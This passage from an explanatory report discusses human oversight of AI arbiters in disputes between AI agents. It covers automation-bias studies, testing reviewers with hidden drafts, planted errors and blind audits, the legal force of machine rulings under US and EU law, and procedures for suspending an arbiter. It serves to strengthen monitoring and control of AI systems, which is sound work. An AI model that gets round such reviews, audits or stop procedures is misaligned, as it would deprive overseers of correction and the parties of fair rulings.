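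Cost also limits human review. At $60 an hour, half an hour of review costs $30. ADRP's appeal fee is normally 15% of the price for a small purchase, so it would cover one reviewer's time only if the purchase was $200 or more and the appellant lost and got none of the fee back. For smaller purchases, the operator has to subsidise human appeals from other fees or do without them.

### How often people follow the machine

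A reviewer with enough time may still accept a wrong draft. In a 2023 experiment by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024 and found that people and AI working together did worse, on average, than the better of the two working alone.

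The Los Angeles researchers got a more encouraging result from a task closer to arbitration. They gave 66 law students 80 minutes of training and asked them to review 12 debt cases each, spending at most ten minutes per case. One group had an assistant built on GPT-4.1, an older model, that recommended an answer on each legal requirement and quoted the passage supporting it. The students with the assistant answered correctly about 94% of the time, compared with 88% for the others, and took 26% less time on each requirement.

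The assistant helped students most in finding errors that should have reduced the judgment. They found 17 of 18 with its help and 11 without it. When checking the debtor's address, however, they found 12 of 19 defects with help and 13 without. Worledge and colleagues report that students caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted a few that unaided students avoided.

The quotations probably explain the result, because a student could check a date against the quoted page faster than they could find it in about 55 pages of files. A reviewer can check an agent's spending limit the same way. No single quotation can settle whether "Portland" reasonably meant Maine, so the experiment is weaker evidence of how people would review a ruling on meaning.

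Judges also sometimes override software. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, describes a study in which judges followed a pretrial risk tool's recommendations 70% of the time. In another study, of 62 judges, some outperformed the algorithm, apparently because they made good use of information it didn't have. But overrides can also be mistakes, and some may reflect a judge's own prejudice.

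Ben Green reached a harsher conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), which examined 41 policies. He argued that people are mostly unable to do the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it anyway makes a faulty system look acceptable and shifts blame from those who chose the system to the person who was supposed to catch its mistakes. He would require agencies to show evidence that a proposed form of oversight works before they rely on it.

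Green was writing about governments, but vendors of arbitration have a similar incentive. Mayer Brown suggests that the "human in the loop" may give construction companies the confidence to try the AI Arbitrator. That confidence is justified only if the reviewer finds mistakes. The Los Angeles experiment shows that people can find mistakes under good conditions, which counters the claim that oversight never works. It also supports Green's demand for evidence, since nobody could have predicted from a job description which defects the students would miss.

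### Testing the reviewers

An operator can measure how much a draft influences reviewers by hiding it at first. The reviewer reads the submissions, records a provisional decision, then opens the draft and makes a final one. Doing this for every case would lose most of the time the draft saves, but a random fifth of cases may be enough. Suppose reviewers approve 97% of drafts they see from the start, but their provisional decisions match the draft in only 88% of the cases where it is hidden. The nine-point gap shows the draft's influence. Some of that influence may be legitimate, because a good draft can point out a clause the reviewer overlooked.

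Planted errors test whether reviewers are still paying attention. Someone who reviews 16 drafts a day, of which 5% are wrong, sees less than one mistake a day on average and can easily stop looking. Airport screeners face the same problem, so some X-ray machines insert images of fictitious weapons to keep them alert. An arbitration service could take closed cases, add a misquoted term or leave out a key document, and mix them with live cases, as in a disguised test of the arbiter. If reviewers catch 40 of 50 planted errors, their catch rate is 80%, with a 95% interval of about 69% to 91%. Obvious errors would inflate the catch rate, so the set should include mistakes the arbiter has made.

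Random audits measure the errors that remain after review. Independent people decide a sample of closed cases again without seeing the rulings. If they find 40 errors in 400 rulings, the estimated error rate is 10%, and the margin is

1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 ÷ 400) ≈ 0.03

or about three percentage points. The margin is almost the same whether the service issued 15,000 rulings or 15 million. At half an hour each, 400 cases take 200 hours, or 25 working days for one person.

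The auditors must assess each case without seeing the ruling, because they can defer to it too. If seeing the ruling made them overlook three errors in ten, a true error rate of 10% would be measured as 7%. Their own mistakes can also make the estimate too high. If each case has two possible outcomes and 10% of rulings are wrong, auditors who are right 95% of the time would disagree with 14% of rulings. The Los Angeles researchers had three people assess each case independently and used the majority's answer.

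An audit can lead to a better model or rule, but it corrects few individual rulings. An arbiter that decides 15,000 disputes a day with a 10% error rate would make 1,500 mistakes a day, and a monthly audit of 400 cases would find about 40 mistakes.

Services should also publish how often reviewers change drafts or reverse rulings, with separate figures for each type of dispute. A reversal rate of zero can mean that the drafts are excellent or that reviewers approve them without reading them. Also publishing the share of planted errors that reviewers catch helps to distinguish the two.

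Finally, AI can help the reviewers. Worledge and colleagues describe an earlier experiment with 206 law students in which highlighting passages in legal complaints cut the time needed by 30% without a measurable loss of quality. Giving students only a summary improved neither speed nor quality. Reviewers of AI awards should therefore get highlighted originals, since a summary may contain the same misreading as the draft award. Using an AI assistant from another company is only a partial safeguard because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Asking it to find the best evidence against the draft might help more, though this needs testing.

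### The legal force of a machine's ruling

A human signature can matter legally even if it doesn't make the decision more accurate. The Federal Arbitration Act of 1925 requires American courts to enforce arbitration agreements and awards, and Congress had no reason then to consider an arbiter that wasn't a person. Amy Schmitz, a law professor at Ohio State University, told Bloomberg that enforcement is questionable if no human signs off on the award. The opposing argument is that the parties agreed to a machine's decision, and courts must enforce agreements according to their terms under the Act. No American court appears to have settled the question.

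John LaPaglia, who bought games through Valve's Steam platform, lost an antitrust arbitration against the company in January 2025. In *LaPaglia v. Valve*, he asked a federal court to set the award aside, partly on the ground that the arbitrator had outsourced his role to AI. According to Valve's reply, quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), the only evidence was that a law clerk had asked ChatGPT whether AI could have written one paragraph of the award.

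In *Lapaglia v. Valve Corporation* (2025), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California left the AI claim undecided. It dismissed the case on 9 December because it had no jurisdiction. The Act doesn't by itself let federal courts hear a challenge to an award, and LaPaglia's petition raised no other question of federal law. The remaining route requires that the parties be citizens of different states and that more than $75,000 be at stake, but the award was for zero dollars and LaPaglia had sought at most $9,800.16 in damages. Valve told the court that a state court in Washington had already confirmed the award.

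Most disputes between agents will involve far less than $75,000, so challenges to the rulings will usually belong in state courts, where some old law could help a challenger. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes an 1853 authority saying that an award could be set aside because the arbitrators had other people examine the accounts and adopted their conclusions without looking at the vouchers. An arbitrator who signs an AI's draft without opening the evidence has done something similar, although parties who accept the American Arbitration Association's rules have at least agreed that the AI will make a preliminary decision.

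A challenger would still be unlikely to succeed. David Horton, a law professor at the University of California, Davis, told Bloomberg that courts can overturn an award only on narrow grounds, such as misconduct, bias or an arbitrator exceeding their powers. Courts generally can't examine the arbitrator's reasoning, and he doubts that one invented citation would be enough to overturn an award.

California's governor signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), bars arbitrators from delegating "any part of their decisionmaking process" to generative AI and from relying on AI-generated information from outside the record without telling the parties first. The law sets no starting date, so it will probably take effect on 1 January 2027, like most California laws signed this year.

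According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 574* (2026), an earlier version of the bill also banned arbitrators from delegating any task to AI if doing so could influence a decision. The American Arbitration Association opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Commenting on the earlier wording in *AI in ADR*, former judge Puri (2026) predicted that it would make the AI Arbitrator virtually unusable in California. The final law is shorter but keeps the central ban. The association could argue that an arbitrator who is free to rewrite everything has delegated nothing, or that the parties, not the arbitrator, gave the AI its role. An opponent could reply that a preliminary decision is plainly part of the process. Horton thinks a complete ban on AI in arbitration might also conflict with federal law.

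The California ban may not reach a scheme like GenLayer's, which has no human arbitrator who could delegate. It also depends less on courts, because if software has already moved the money out of escrow, the loser is the one who has to sue.

European law protects individuals more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These rights cover sole traders but not limited companies.

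An arbitrator's token signature may not be enough to avoid Article 22. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI draft that a human arbitrator almost always approves might count as the decision. The operator's record of which drafts arbitrators changed would then be important evidence.

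Annex III of the EU's AI Act classifies AI systems as high-risk if they help courts interpret facts and law and apply the law to a case, or do similar work in alternative dispute resolution. For alternative dispute resolution, the preamble limits this to proceedings whose outcome has legal effects for the parties. Article 14 requires that the people overseeing such a system be able to understand its limits, avoid relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. Article 26 adds that they need competence, training and authority, which covers two of the six conditions above.

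These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties until 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, including those for dispute resolution. The separate right to a human review in consumer disputes takes effect in September 2028. Article 14 doesn't require a person to decide each case, but a panel that nobody can override or stop would be hard to reconcile with it.

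### Which conflicts people can review one by one

Reviewing a single case makes sense only if the result can still be reversed when the reviewer finishes and the likely benefit outweighs the effort of the review. The four kinds of conflict differ greatly in these respects.

| Conflict | Review of single cases | What else people should control |
|---|---|---|
| Shared resource | Only for costly bookings made well ahead | Limits, shares and priorities |
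| Contradictory commands | Only if the system can wait safely | Order of precedence and emergency rules |
| Disagreement over a fact | When the stake is large or the evidence conflicts | Quality of records, audits of small cases |
| Disagreement over performance | Often, especially for a new kind of case | Acceptance criteria and standard remedies |

AURA rejected 548 proposals in five short test runs, too many for a person to consider individually. Engineers could still decide how much capacity the protected users should get, look at a sample of rejections and change the limits. SARC refuses an action when no reviewer answers in time. That is a sensible default for a purchase order, but the Überlingen crash shows that it can't work for two aircraft on a collision course.

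In disagreements over facts, a human reviewer helps most when they can get evidence the AI panel lacked, such as by calling the carrier. If the file doesn't show when the sofa tore, a person reading the same file can't settle the question any better than a model can. For small sums, an operator could let the AI rulings stand, audit a sample of them and reserve human appeals for parties with new evidence.

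Reviewers' scarce time is best spent on disagreements over performance, because the answer often depends on what people in a trade consider acceptable. If 40 disputes concern the same clause, a reviewer should decide the first few carefully and rewrite the clause rather than judge each dispute separately. The arbiter can then handle the rest under audit.

Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, which means monitoring results over many cases and changing the system. Systemic oversight suits fast conflicts, but somebody must have the power to act on the findings. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, shows how this power shrinks as agents cross organisational boundaries. A company that runs every agent can change or stop them all. On a platform that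 several companies share, each can act only within the agreed rules. In an open environment, no central authority governs the agents.

The contract should therefore state, before trading begins, who can suspend automatic rulings, for which types of dispute and on what evidence. For example, it could require a suspension if auditors check 400 rulings and find more than 15% wrong. A system with a true error rate of 10% would almost never fail that test by chance.

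A procedure for stopping an arbiter also has to specify what happens next, because the conflicts will remain. Payments can stay in escrow while people work through the most urgent cases. Heating controllers can return to a fixed temperature, and delivery firms can go back to an agreed timetable. The operator should rehearse the switch to these defaults, since an untested stop button may fail when it is needed. If nobody has the power to stop the arbiter on an open network, a principal can only limit how much its agent can commit there or keep the agent out.
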